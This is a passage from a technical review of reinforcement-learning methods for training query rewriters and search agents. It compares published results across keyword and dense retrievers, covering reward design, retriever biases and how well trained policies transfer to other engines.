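LEADS, the supervised system in the table, is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reference queries that GPT-4o wrote and people annotated. Jiang and colleagues argue that imitation pulls a model towards the reference queries whether or not they retrieve well, and their own figures make this plausible. GPT-4o's queries found less than 20% of the relevant papers on PubMed, so it was a poor source of queries to imitate, although LEADS did outperform it. *QREF* gives a similar reason for adding reinforcement learning after supervised training, which it says mainly teaches the surface patterns of rewriting.

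Still, the 40-point gap on PubMed probably overstates what the change of method alone achieved, because the two systems also started from different models. Jiang and colleagues ran a closer comparison on a related task, writing SQL queries for databases. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter coding model in two ways, once by imitation of human-written SQL with GPT-4o's reasoning added, and once by reinforcement learning on whether the query returned the right data. Reinforcement learning scored 49.0% against 46.2% for imitation on the BIRD dataset and 74.9% against 66.9% on Spider, gains of about 3 and 8 points. Human experts write SQL that mostly works, and imitation works much better when the examples are good.

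Jiang and colleagues describe their training as free of supervised data, meaning that nobody had to supply reference queries. The training still needed labels showing which documents were relevant. For the medical engines, these came from thousands of systematic reviews, whose writers had already searched, read and decided what to cite. A company that wanted to train a rewriter for its internal documents would have to find or create such labels itself.

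Having the model reason before writing a query added 13 points on PubMed and 10 on ClinicalTrials.gov. Jiang and colleagues think reasoning helped mainly by making the model try more varied queries early on. As evidence, they note that the reasoning grew shorter from about step 50 of training, once the model had found a strategy that worked. If the model needed reasoning to compose each query, the reasoning would probably stay long, as it does when models train on mathematics.

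The 13-point difference may somewhat overstate the benefit of reasoning, because the researchers stopped the run without reasoning early. That model's queries had grown so long that a test at step 1,000 took about 10.5 hours, compared with one hour for the other models. Reasoning also didn't help in every case, as one of the SQL models scored 70.2% on Spider without it and 68.8% with it.

### Where the gains shrink

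The medical engines left a lot of room for improvement. To see what happens when there is less room, Jiang and colleagues trained rewriters for BM25 and for dense retrievers on the same collections. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for the original query and for the trained rewriter's query. The dense retriever is BGE in the first four rows, E5 for SciFact, and Contriever for the three subject subsets of MS MARCO.

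| Collection | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims to check) | 44.2 → 66.4 | 82.5 → 84.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 61.1 → 63.1 | 70.0 → 70.1 |
| NFCorpus (medical questions) | 14.7 → 34.0 | 37.0 → 37.7 |
| MS MARCO (web questions) | 44.8 → 53.1 | 70.4 → 70.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 57.3 → 64.6 | 64.5 → 66.4 |
| MS MARCO, health | 32.5 → 34.7 | 32.4 → 32.5 |
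| MS MARCO, science | 38.8 → 41.1 | 31.1 → 36.1 |
| MS MARCO, technology | 51.3 → 53.8 | 49.8 → 52.3 |

Averaged over the eight rows, the gain is 8.3 points with BM25 and 1.5 with the dense retrievers. BGE's earlier training included questions from FEVER, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and on those collections leaving the query unchanged often works best. For example, the trained rewriter passed the question "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" to BGE unchanged and scored 0.88, while GPT-4o added words about birth dates and ages and scored 0.

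Prior training can't be the whole explanation, though. Contriever was not trained on MS MARCO, and it gained 5 points on science questions but only 0.1 on health questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small rewriter had too little medical knowledge or that Contriever had reached its limit on health questions, but the experiment doesn't show which.

The gains with BM25 also look smaller when the baseline is the same Qwen model, prompted but not trained. On NFCorpus, the trained model scored 19.3 points above the original query but only 4.8 points above the untrained model, which reached 29.2. On FEVER, the untrained model reached 55.5, so reinforcement learning added about half of the 22-point gain. On SciFact, which had only 818 training questions, the trained rewriter scored below prompted Claude models with both retrievers. The main MS MARCO results come from 43 test questions,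 so a difference of a few points there could easily be chance.

Writing 13,332 queries and retrieving results from 5.42 million documents took 352 seconds with BM25 and 12,232 seconds with a dense retriever, about 35 times as long. When both used trained rewriters, BM25 also ranked documents better than Contriever on all three subject subsets of MS MARCO. For an organization that already runs a keyword engine, training a rewriter could therefore be a cheaper upgrade than moving to dense retrieval, but this depends on the collection. On FEVER, BM25 with the trained rewriter still scored 16 points lower than BGE with no rewriter.

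### Learning from pairs of queries

PPO updates the rewriter while it searches, whereas LeReT, the system in *Grounding by Trying* (Hsu, Khattab and colleagues, 2025), first tries out queries and records how well each one retrieves, then trains the model to prefer the better ones. LeReT answers questions that need several documents, so it searches in rounds, called hops, and reads the results of each hop before writing the next query.

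At each hop LeReT writes three or four queries for the same question, each with a different set of worked examples in its prompt. The retriever, ColBERTv2, runs them all over a collection of Wikipedia abstracts. A program scores the documents collected so far by average precision:

AP = (1 / R) × sum of P(k) over the ranks k that hold a relevant document

where R is the number of relevant documents and P(k) is the share of the first k results that are relevant. With two relevant documents, at ranks 1 and 3, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. Whenever two queries for the same question score differently, they become a training pair, with q⁺ as the better query and q⁻ as the worse.

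The model then trains in two stages. It imitates queries written with the best of the prompts, so that it no longer needs the worked examples. After that it learns from the pairs by minimizing

(log[π(q⁺) / π₀(q⁺)] − log[π(q⁻) / π₀(q⁻)] − 1/(2τ))²

where π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. Hsu and colleagues set τ to 0.05, which makes the last term 10. The loss is lowest when the odds of the better query over the worse have grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it rises again if they grow further. The target is the same for every pair. A query that won by a hair counts as much as one that found everything while its rival found nothing, so this method discards the size of the difference, which GRPO at least partly uses.

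Recall after the last hop rose for both models on both datasets. HoVer is a fact-checking dataset whose claims need up to four hops.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Best prompting method | After imitation | After learning from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 54.7 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma 2 9B | 70.9 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 79.9 |
| HoVer, Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 59.7 | 66.9 | 76.9 |
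| HoVer, Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 79.4 |

In three of the four rows, imitation alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain. This fits the SQL results better than it fits LEADS. LeReT's model imitates queries from a prompt that the researchers had tuned for retrieval, so it learns from good examples. Training on the pairs then adds another 7 to 10 points in every row, and the table gives no evidence that more prompting would have closed that gap.

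The result depended on whether the model had tried the right queries. Hsu and colleagues reached 78.1% recall on HotpotQA when they varied the prompts to get diverse queries, but only 69.9% in a matching run that made the model's sampling more random instead. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem in their SAGE experiments, where the model settled on copying the question under plain training.

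LeReT also requires labels showing which Wikipedia articles support each answer. Hsu and colleagues tried scoring each query on the correctness of the final answer instead. Recall for Llama on HotpotQA then reached 64.5%, compared with 77.1% with the labels. In a quarter of the resulting query pairs, the query scored as better had retrieved worse documents, and in another 38% the two had retrieved equally good ones, because the reader model sometimes answered correctly from memory or answered incorrectly despite having the right documents.

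The researchers also replaced ColBERTv2 with Azure AI Search, a commercial Microsoft product, and retrained from scratch. Llama's recall rose from 18.5% to 60.0% on HotpotQA and from 31.2% to 62.6% on HoVer. Most of the gain came from better prompts, which alone raised recall to 50.7% and 52.1%. The result is good evidence that the method works on an engine whose workings the trainer doesn't control. But the researchers had uploaded the Wikipedia abstracts to Azure themselves, so the test gives little evidence about searching the open web, which has advertising, duplicates and constantly changing pages.

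### Several rewrites for one question

Nogueira and Cho found no significant gain from rewriting a query more than once. In an experiment from October 2026, Coelho, Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion for conversations, where a question such as "when was it released?" makes no sense without the earlier turns. In their paper, *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, a 4-billion-parameter model can rewrite the same question up to five times and reads the top five passages after each attempt. Each time, the model can restate the question so that it stands alone, rephrase it, write a short imaginary passage that might answer it, or stop.

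The model first learned to imitate a larger model's search sessions, then trained with GRPO, with BM25 as the search engine. Only the last query earned a reward, which was 2 if the right passage ranked first, falling to 1 at rank 10 and 0 by rank 100. Plain nDCG@3 would have given most early attempts a reward of zero because it counts only the top three results.

The table gives nDCG@3, multiplied by 100, on two sets of conversations. Conversations in TopiOCQA often change topic partway through. ConvSearch-R1, the strongest earlier rewriter, also learned from retrieval rewards, but it writes one query without seeing any results.

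| System | TopiOCQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|
| The user's last turn, unchanged | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| ConvSearch-R1, better of two versions | 36.2 | 54.8 |
| One free-form rewrite | 32.5 | 54.4 |
| One rewrite of a chosen type | 22.5 | 53.7 |
| Up to five rewrites, imitation only | 17.5 | 36.3 |
| Up to five rewrites, full training | 40.6 | 55.8 |

Repetition adds 8 points on TopiOCQA and 1.4 on QReCC over the single free-form rewrite, which is the fairest comparison because the model and training procedure are the same. The improvement comes from better ordering of the first few results. The share of questions with the right passage in the top ten was no higher than ConvSearch-R1's on TopiOCQA and slightly lower on QReCC.

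The benefit of rewriting a query several times depended on the stage of training. Before any training, the model scored 8.5 on TopiOCQA with several rewrites and 2.9 with one. Imitation training removed that advantage, with the multi-step model scoring 17.5 and the single-step model 18.8. At that stage, the multi-step model searched only 1.7 times per question on average. After reinforcement learning, it searched 4.9 times on TopiOCQA. Without being instructed to, it usually restated the question first, sometimes rephrased it, and finished by writing a hypothetical passage.

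Copying could inflate the score in that last step, because a passage taken from the results and sent back as a query should come out at rank 1. Coelho and colleagues checked for this by looking for runs of eight words that the imaginary passages shared with the retrieved ones, and in the median case there were none. The model did use what it had read, however. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with those from an unrelated question, nDCG@3 on TopiOCQA fell from 40.6 to 25.3. In effect, the model learns the collection's vocabulary from a first search and applies it in a later one, which a single-step rewriter cannot do.

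The model also did well on a third set of conversations that it had not trained on, and with dense retrievers that were new to it. But the repeated searching takes extra computation. On TopiOCQA, 93% of the searches reached a fifth query, and the model had more passages to read before writing each new one. The reward did not penalize the extra steps.

### Recall and the amount of reading

DeepRetrieval's medical reward measured what a query found but did not account for how much a person would have to read. The amount of reading matters in patent search, where professionals look for earlier documents that might invalidate an application and have to read the sets they retrieve. Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, used 38,397 search reports from the Japan Patent Office to build a search environment that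 could run both the experts' queries and a model's.

Qwen3.5-9B, prompted without additional training, found 97.4% of the cited patents, slightly more than the experts' 96.6%. DeepRetrieval's advantage over prompted models from 2024 may therefore be smaller against newer ones, though finding patents and finding medical papers are different tasks. But the median cited patent appeared in a result set of 995 documents, compared with 282 for the experts, so Qwen3.5-9B was much worse at narrowing the search to a number of results someone could read.

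Kawano and colleagues therefore rewarded the narrowing itself. A result set with h documents has the value

s(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/100)²)

and a query earns the increase in this value when it keeps a patent that an earlier query had already found and returns it in a smaller set. If a patent first turns up among 1,000 documents and a later query keeps it among 50, the value rises from 0.01 to 0.80, so the later query earns 0.79 for that patent. The first discovery earns nothing, which leaves the model free to begin broadly. The training samples search strategies, runs them and then imitates them with extra weight on the queries that earned credit. It is simpler than PPO or GRPO, and there is no penalty for queries that fail.

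| Search strategy | Cited patents found | Median size of the smallest set containing one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96.6% | 282 |
| Model after imitating experts | 79.8% | 768 |
| Trained on a score for the whole strategy | 99.2% | 129.5 |
| Trained on credit for narrowing | 87.5% | 48.5 |

Both kinds of feedback improved on imitation by a wide margin, but the resulting models searched differently. A patent examiner who must not miss anything would prefer the third row, and one with little time might accept the fourth. The figures slightly overstate how well the models would work in practice, because they count only the best set for each patent. A real user doesn't know in advance which set that is and would have to look through several. The researchers also used their own search engine, with the same fixed rules in training and testing.

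In similar work for medicine, Kawano and colleagues describe AutoBool, which uses GRPO to train a model to write Boolean queries for systematic reviews. Its reward includes precision as well as recall, which discourages queries that leave the reviewer with 3,000 records to screen.

### Companies that train on their own engines

Several 2026 papers come from large commercial search services. The company that trains the rewriter also owns the engine, so the engine is a black box only to the rewriter. These companies rarely have labels for the right products or videos across millions of queries, so they use their own models to judge the results.

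*CoRe* (2026) describes a rewriter for a web-scale video search engine. It writes several versions of a query, scores them, and trains on pairs of the best and the worst. If the original query scores higher than every rewrite by a set margin, it becomes the preferred example, so the model also learns when to leave a query unchanged. SAGE, by contrast, penalized unchanged queries. Which approach is right depends on whether better rewrites exist.

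The relevance score in *CoRe* comes from the same model that ranks the videos for users. This keeps training close to the live system, but the rewriter can't learn about that model's mistakes. If the model overrates some kind of video, queries that retrieve such videos get higher rewards. *Relevance Matters* (2026), on online shopping, also takes its reward from the engine's output. It trains with GRPO against an offline copy of the search engine and adds up scores for the rewrite's relevance, how productive it is, and what it adds to the original query.

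*LEAPS* (2026) contains the best check on this practice. It expands queries for Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. A model called the Verifier judges which products are relevant, and the reward is based on the number of distinct relevant products that a set of rewrites retrieves. On 5,000 query-product pairs, the Verifier agreed with trained human annotators about 95% of the time. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning on 1,000 queries with human judgements as the reward. The resulting model scored 0.82 on F1@20, a measure that combines precision and recall in the top 20 results, compared with 0.81 for the model trained on the Verifier's judgements.

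The repeated training is the more informative of the two checks, because a judge can agree with people on ordinary products and still be wrong about the unusual ones that a trained rewriter learns to bring up. But with 1,000 queries, a rewriter has less chance to find the Verifier's weaknesses than in a full training run.

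## Comparisons between retrievers: learned query styles and their transfer

A study needs at least two retrievers to distinguish general search skill from adaptation to one engine. Some researchers have directly measured which kinds of queries work well with different retrievers, others have compared the queries that training produces for each, and a few have tested a trained policy on an engine it had never used.

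### What dense retrievers reward besides relevance

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured retriever bias with pairs of documents that differ in one respect. They took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence stating a particular fact, and turned each fact into a question. For each kind of bias, they built 250 pairs and compared the scores each retriever gave the two documents. In the pairs below, both documents contain the answer.

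| Bias | Document that scored higher | Document that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Position | the answer sentence comes first | the same sentence comes last |
| Brevity | the answer sentence alone | the answer sentence and the rest of the article |
| Literal match | uses the same form of a name as the query | uses another form, such as "New York City" for "NYC" |
| Repetition | adds two sentences that repeat the name | adds two sentences without it |

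The evidence for each preference is a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. It shows that a preference is consistent, but not how many ranks a result moves because of it.

The researchers then combined the biases. One document named the subject of the question twice and included a sentence about it that lacked the answer. The other contained the answer sentence, with four sentences from an unrelated article on either side. Six dense retrievers chose the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs, and two other retrievers, ColBERTv2 and ReasonIR-8B, chose it in about 8%. The test shows how large the combined effect can get, but few real pages surround a fact with unrelated sentences, so these rates don't indicate how often ordinary searches fail.

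A rewriter can exploit only some of these biases. It can exploit a retriever's preference for exact matches of names by learning which form of a name the documents use, but it cannot exploit a fixed bonus for short documents.

Dense retrievers can also rank passages written by language models above human passages with the same meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) credits Dai and colleagues with finding this preference and naming it source bias. To find out where it comes from, Huang, Bi and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that pair human passages with machine-written counterparts (*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, 2026). Their measure takes the top five results, weights each rank as nDCG does, and subtracts the machine-written share from the human share, so a negative value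 means a preference for machine text.

The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels had negative scores in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, although some were too small to be statistically significant. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. Contriever, which learned without relevance labels, scored +0.280 on MS MARCO and −0.273 on HotpotQA. When Huang and colleagues trained it further on MS MARCO's labels, its MS MARCO score fell to +0.012, a shift towards machine text, but its HotpotQA score rose to −0.004, a shift away from it. They describe the shift towards machine text as consistent, which the HotpotQA result contradicts.

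Their explanation is that retrievers may learn this preference from the relevance labels. Passages that annotators marked as relevant are, on average, easier for a language model to predict than the rest of the collection, and so are machine-written passages. A retriever trained to pick out relevant passages may therefore come to favour machine-written ones. But predictability correlated only weakly with the retrievers' scores, at −0.033 to −0.021, so it can explain only a small part of the preference.

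These results, which concern documents, show that a retriever picks up features of its training data that have little to do with relevance. Retrievers with different training may therefore work best with different wording. The results don't show that a machine-written query works better than a human one.

### An early case of odd learned language

Reinforcement learning was producing unnatural queries well before large language models. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to rewrite Jeopardy! clues for a question-answering system. The agent started as a translation model with extra training on questions, and its rewrites were initially more grammatical than the clues, restoring missing function words and question words. After reinforcement learning, its rewrites were less probable as English than either the clues or its earlier rewrites.

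*Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018) found that the agent was giving certain words more weight, adding related words and reducing words to simpler forms, which are all standard techniques in information retrieval. At least some of its odd language was therefore useful. But the agent was adapting to a system that reads text and answers questions, so the experiment doesn't show how a retriever would have responded.

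### One training method, four retrievers

Yuan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of learned query styles. They used GRPO, with nDCG@10 as the reward, to train rewriters for four retrievers: BM25, Contriever, the small dense retriever all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the more capable Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. They took the questions from RAGBench, a benchmark of more than 100,000 samples from fields such as medicine, finance and law, and pooled its documents into one collection.

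They also varied how much guidance the prompt contained. A general prompt listed five rewriting methods and did not name the retriever. An exploratory prompt named it and described it briefly. A specific prompt prescribed a style for each retriever: keywords for BM25 and, for Contriever, an imaginary document of the kind the user wants. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 11 sets of questions.

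| Retriever | Original question | General prompt | Exploratory prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 45.5 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| BM25 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 56.9 | 56.2 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 61.5 | 64.1 | – | – |

The general prompt comes closest to using a black-box engine, where the retriever is unknown. It accounts for 9 of the 10.8 points gained with Contriever and 8.1 of the 11.9 gained with BM25, so most of the improvement does not depend on knowing the retriever. On ExpertQA, however, BM25's score fell from 50.6 with the original question to 46.1 with the exploratory prompt.

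As in DeepRetrieval, the stronger dense retrievers left less to gain. In *When should I search more*, the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation also depended on the retriever. With BM25, reinforcement learning found the right passage in the top ten for 61.2% of hard TopiOCQA questions, compared with 38.7% for imitation. With the dense retriever ANCE, both methods reached 54.8%.

The rewriters' styles differed as one might expect from how the retrievers work. Contriever learned from pairs of passages, and when asked who wrote the song "God's Plan", its rewriter produced a short encyclopedia entry with the singer, the year and the album. For BM25, the rewriter reduced "who does dwyane wade play for right now?" to keywords, after reasoning that "Dwyane Wade current team" was a common phrasing. Qwen3-Embedding did better with queries that still resembled questions. In the Contriever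 and BM25 examples, however, the prompt had named the retriever, so the style did not come from the reward alone.

The course of training also suggests that expert advice helped most when the model had little prior knowledge of the retriever. With Contriever, the exploratory prompt brought the fastest progress in the first 50 steps, but the rewriter then settled on keyword matching and stopped improving around step 200. The specific prompt started lower but finished higher. With BM25, the exploratory prompt did better, probably because the text used to pretrain language models includes a lot about BM25.

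Larger rewriters also did better. With Contriever, a 14-billion-parameter model surpassed the level where the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had stopped improving. Its rewards were lower at first, apparently because it tried a wider range of styles. These included short statements, which no prompt had suggested. The rewrite discussed earlier, "Being white and Latino", scored 0.965, compared with 0.542 for "Can someone be both white and Latino?"

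The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably explain why it chose that query. The model ends its reasoning by proposing "Can a person be both white and Latino?", calls this question a statement, and then submits a different query. A single pair of queries also can't show how often statements outperform questions on Contriever.

### The same retriever with new documents

A rewriter could adapt to its training documents as well as to its retriever. To check this, Yuan and colleagues kept Contriever as the retriever and tested its rewriter on BEIR, a group of 14 public collections. The rewriter raised average nDCG@10 from 28.8 with the original queries to 35.0. Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted but not trained for rewriting, lowered it to 27.0 with a general prompt and 27.4 with advice about Contriever, so advice alone apparently could not replace training, at least for this model.

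| BEIR collection | Original query | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18.1 | 36.3 |
| TREC-COVID | 17.4 | 32.1 |
| MS MARCO | 36.6 | 49.2 |
| HotpotQA | 41.0 | 52.4 |
| NFCorpus | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| ArguAna | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Quora | 83.4 | 77.3 |

RAGBench also draws on MS MARCO and HotpotQA, so the gains on those two are weaker evidence of generalization than the gains on Natural Questions and TREC-COVID. Three of the 14 collections got worse. The largest drop, on Quora, may come from the task, which is to find duplicates of a question. The documents are themselves questions, so a rewriter that turns questions into passages or statements moves them away from their targets. The right style therefore depends on the documents as well as the retriever. The original Quora queries also scored 83.4, which left little room for improvement.

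The researchers also tested the rewriters on FinAgentBench, a specialized benchmark that uses American companies' financial filings. All four retrievers improved slightly. Contriever rose from 6.4 to 7.4 and Qwen3-Embedding from 9.1 to 10.8. Most of the relevant passages still ranked low or were missing.

### A distance between query styles

To compare the styles numerically, Yuan and colleagues introduced a measure called RE-MMD, for Retrieval Environment Maximum Mean Discrepancy. It starts with two sets of successful queries, one from each retriever, and a function k that gives the similarity of any two queries:

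RE-MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different queries from the first set, and y and y′ are different queries from the second. If queries resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, the terms cancel and the distance is about zero. The distance grows as the sets become less alike.

The researchers used two versions of k. For differences in meaning, they turned each query into a vector u with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and computed

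k = exp(−‖u − u′‖² / 2σ²)

where u′ is the vector of the other query. For differences in form, they gave each query a list of word weights, with rare words weighted more, and took the dot product of the two lists. A keyword query and an imaginary passage about the same basketball player would be close in meaning but share few words.

Multiplied by 100, the distances in meaning were mostly below 2 and the distances in form were often above 20, especially between BM25 and dense retrievers. Yuan and colleagues conclude that rewriters for different retrievers express the same information need in different styles, and that a policy trained for one retriever will generally not transfer reliably to another.

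The measure supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. No rewriter was run on a retriever other than its own, so the failure to transfer is inferred from the distance between the queries. A large distance need not mean a large loss in retrieval performance, because a retriever may work well with more than one style.

The contrast between 2 and 20 is also hard to interpret, because the two versions of k have different scales. When σ is large, the distance in meaning is roughly the squared gap between the average vectors divided by σ². Doubling σ would then cut that distance to a quarter without any change in the queries. A more useful baseline would be the distance between two rewriters trained separately for the same retriever. If those also differed greatly in form, much of the distance between retrievers would be due to chance in training.

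### Moving a rewriter to another retriever

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did make the swap in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, using 2,145 internal documents from LG Uplus, the South Korean company where they work. A language model generated long questions that each document could answer, so the company didn't have to label anything by hand. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO, with nDCG as the reward, separately for each of four retrievers: a BM25 engine, a dense retriever for Korean, a hybrid that merges the ranked lists of those two, and ColQwen2.5, which searches images of pages.

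The table shows nDCG@3 multiplied by 100, with a row for each rewriter and a column for each retriever. The scores in the last column come from a different set of questions than those in the other three.

| Rewriter | BM25 | Dense | Hybrid | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 72.9 | 74.1 | 81.9 | 73.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 25.6 | 27.0 | 73.5 |
| Trained on BM25 | 79.7 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 41.3 |
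| Trained on dense | 10.3 | 71.0 | 65.5 | 42.3 |
| Trained on hybrid | 74.6 | 72.8 | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Trained on page images | 21.4 | 27.9 | 27.1 | 82.1 |

Of the 12 cases in which a rewriter was used with a retriever it was not trained on, only two beat the original question, and both involved the rewriter trained on the hybrid. In the other ten, a company that changed its search engine would have got better results with the rewriter turned off. The worst result came from using the rewriter trained on the dense retriever with BM25. The score fell to 10.3, half that of the untrained model, so training had made the rewriter worse in that case.

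Still, some of what the rewriters learned transferred between engines. On the dense retriever, the untrained model scored 25.6 and the rewriter trained on that retriever scored 71.0, a gain of 45.4 points. The rewriter trained only on BM25 gained 30.8 points there, about two thirds as much. The rewriter trained on the dense retriever showed no gain on BM25. Learning to include the right words for BM25 may also help with a dense retriever, but a query with the right meaning and the wrong words doesn't work on BM25.

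With text documents, the untrained model's rewrites cut BM25's score from 72.9 to 20.0. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning not to damage the query, which helps on any engine but is hardly a search skill. On the dense and hybrid retrievers, even the rewriters trained for them scored slightly below the original question.

The rewriter for page images produced strange queries. It repeated whole sentences and kept adding a phrase that translates as "must be expanded", for instance that the camera cover function "needs to be expanded". Its queries averaged 504 characters, compared with 191 for the originals, and raised nDCG@3 from 73.8 to 82.1. Repetition can add emphasis, but the phrase about expansion has no obvious purpose. Training may have reinforced it only because it appeared alongside useful wording, since GRPO gives every token in a query the same advantage.

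### Search agents on unfamiliar engines

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) got a different result with search agents in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They used PPO to train three agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, mainly rewarding correct final answers. In training, all three searched the same copy of Wikipedia, one with BM25, one with the dense retriever E5, and one with a faster version of E5 that finds the nearest vectors only approximately.

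The researchers then tested each agent on all three engines and on Google. They used 512 questions: 125 from Bamboogle (questions that need several facts), 198 from GPQA (difficult science questions) and 189 from SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table combines their results for the three sets into one overall percentage of correct answers.

| Engine in training | Tested on BM25 | Tested on approximate E5 | Tested on exact E5 | Tested on Google |
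|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 44.1 |
| Approximate E5 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 48.0 |
| Exact E5 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 47.3 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the agents generalize well to other engines, and the table shows no sign that training on an engine gives an agent an advantage there. The best agent on each of the three training engines had trained on a different one. The test engine mattered far more than the training engine, as every agent did best with Google.

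The test could have missed a small home advantage. With 512 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, and most of the differences within a column are no larger than that. Including GPQA also makes differences harder to detect, because its average score varied only from 29.3% to 31.3% across the four engines. Without GPQA there is still no clear home advantage, but the agent trained with BM25 does worse on Google, with 52% correct against 57% and 59% for the other two. Training with a weak engine may have led to poorer search habits in general, rather than habits specific to that engine.

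Jin and colleagues trained one agent with an extremely weak engine, which returned random passages. The agent soon stopped searching because searches did not help it earn the reward. The next table shows the average percentage of correct answers over seven sets of questions, with each agent tested on the engine it was trained with.

| Engine | Correct answers | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
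| Random passages | 24.1% | the agent stopped searching |
| BM25 | 35.2% | the number of searches gradually rose |
| Approximate E5 | 37.9% | the agent made moderate use of search |
| Exact E5 | 43.0% | the agent made moderate use of search |

One question was which member of the Hells Angels, a motorcycle club, stabbed an audience member at a rock concert in 1969. The agent trained on random passages did not search, placed the event at Woodstock, invented a victim and answered "Manson". The agent trained with BM25 searched three times, got mostly passages about the Rolling Stones and also answered wrongly. The agent trained with E5 searched once and gave the right name, Alan Passaro.

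The grid of engine swaps doesn't include the agent trained on random passages. That agent would probably have transferred badly, because a better engine can't help an agent that never sends it a query. The table therefore shows robustness only for agents trained with an engine good enough to make searching worthwhile.

### Why rewriters and agents give different results

The studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to establish why Cha and colleagues' rewriters broke down on new engines and Jin and colleagues' agents did not. The number of searches may be one reason. A single-step rewriter searches only once, so it fails if its style doesn't suit the new retriever, whereas an agent can search again with other words.

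In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the rewriter first turned a question about the dollar losing its status as the world's reserve currency into a long imaginary essay, which scored zero. After seeing the results, it used narrower terms such as "de-dollarization" and "Chinese yuan", and the score rose to 56.8 out of 100. By the fourth attempt, it had adopted the vocabulary of the company reports in the collection and scored 93.7. On average, though, a second search improved the Contriever results by only 0.7 points with the general prompt and 0.2 with the specific one.

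Training on two searches needed a different sampling method to stay stable. The reward was half the first query's nDCG plus all of the second's. With 16 independent attempts, a good second query could therefore score poorly because of a poor first query. Yuan and colleagues instead sampled four first queries and continued each in four ways. The four second queries that follow the same first query share its reward, so that reward cancels out when they are compared.

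The apparent size of a loss also depends on the measure. If a change of engine moves the right passage from first place to third, nDCG falls by half. Jin and colleagues' agents read the top three passages, so they would still have seen it and could have answered correctly. They could also answer some questions without useful search results. The agent trained on random passages got 49.4% of TriviaQA questions right. Final-answer accuracy therefore understates any loss in ranking, though a collapse as large as the one from the dense retriever to BM25 would surely have been visible.

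It is also unclear whether the agents had learned a query style specific to their engine. In the concert example, the agent trained with E5 sent the question to the engine word for word. An outcome reward depends less on the exact phrasing of each query, and an agent that sends plain questions has no special style that a new engine could handle badly. Adding a retrieval reward to such agents' training brought no consistent benefit. The engines were also less varied than they appear in the table, because two of the three use the same E5 vectors.

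Coelho and colleagues' conversational rewriter helps separate these explanations because it makes several searches but is trained only on ranking. The researchers trained it with BM25, then replaced the search engine without further training. The table shows nDCG@3 multiplied by 100.

| Engine in the test | TopiOCQA | QReCC |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (used in training) | 40.6 | 55.8 |
| ANCE | 43.4 | 45.0 |
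| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The rewriter still worked after the retriever was swapped, which suggests that a ranking reward does not by itself prevent transfer. But a score may rise after a swap only because the new retriever is better, and there is no comparison with a rewriter trained on ANCE or Qwen3-Embedding from the start.

ConvSearch-R1, the earlier rewriter that writes only one query, scored 36.2 on TopiOCQA with BM25, behind the multi-step rewriter's 40.6. With ANCE, however, *When should I search more* lists it at 50.1, well ahead of the multi-step rewriter's 43.4. If the two papers' tests are comparable, this suggests that the benefit of searching several times did not carry over to ANCE, even though the multi-step rewriter still worked.

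The multi-step rewriter also complicates the idea that each retriever has one best query style. It was trained with BM25 and usually ended with an imaginary passage, whereas Yuan and colleagues' BM25 rewriter learned to write short keyword queries. Cha and colleagues' BM25 rewriter wrote queries averaging 353 characters, more than twice the length of the originals. The three policies learned different styles for the same ranking formula, depending on the documents, the prompt and whether the model had already seen any results. Imaginary passages also suit some dense retrievers, which may be why the multi-step policy transferred better than most.

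### Training on more than one retriever

If the next engine is unknown, a trainer can try to keep the rewriter from relying on any one retriever. Cha and colleagues' results offer some support for this. The rewriter trained on the hybrid retriever, which merges BM25 and dense results, was the only one that never scored far below the original question. On the dense retriever, it scored slightly higher than the rewriter trained there (72.8 against 71.0), but on BM25 it scored 5 points lower than the rewriter trained on BM25.

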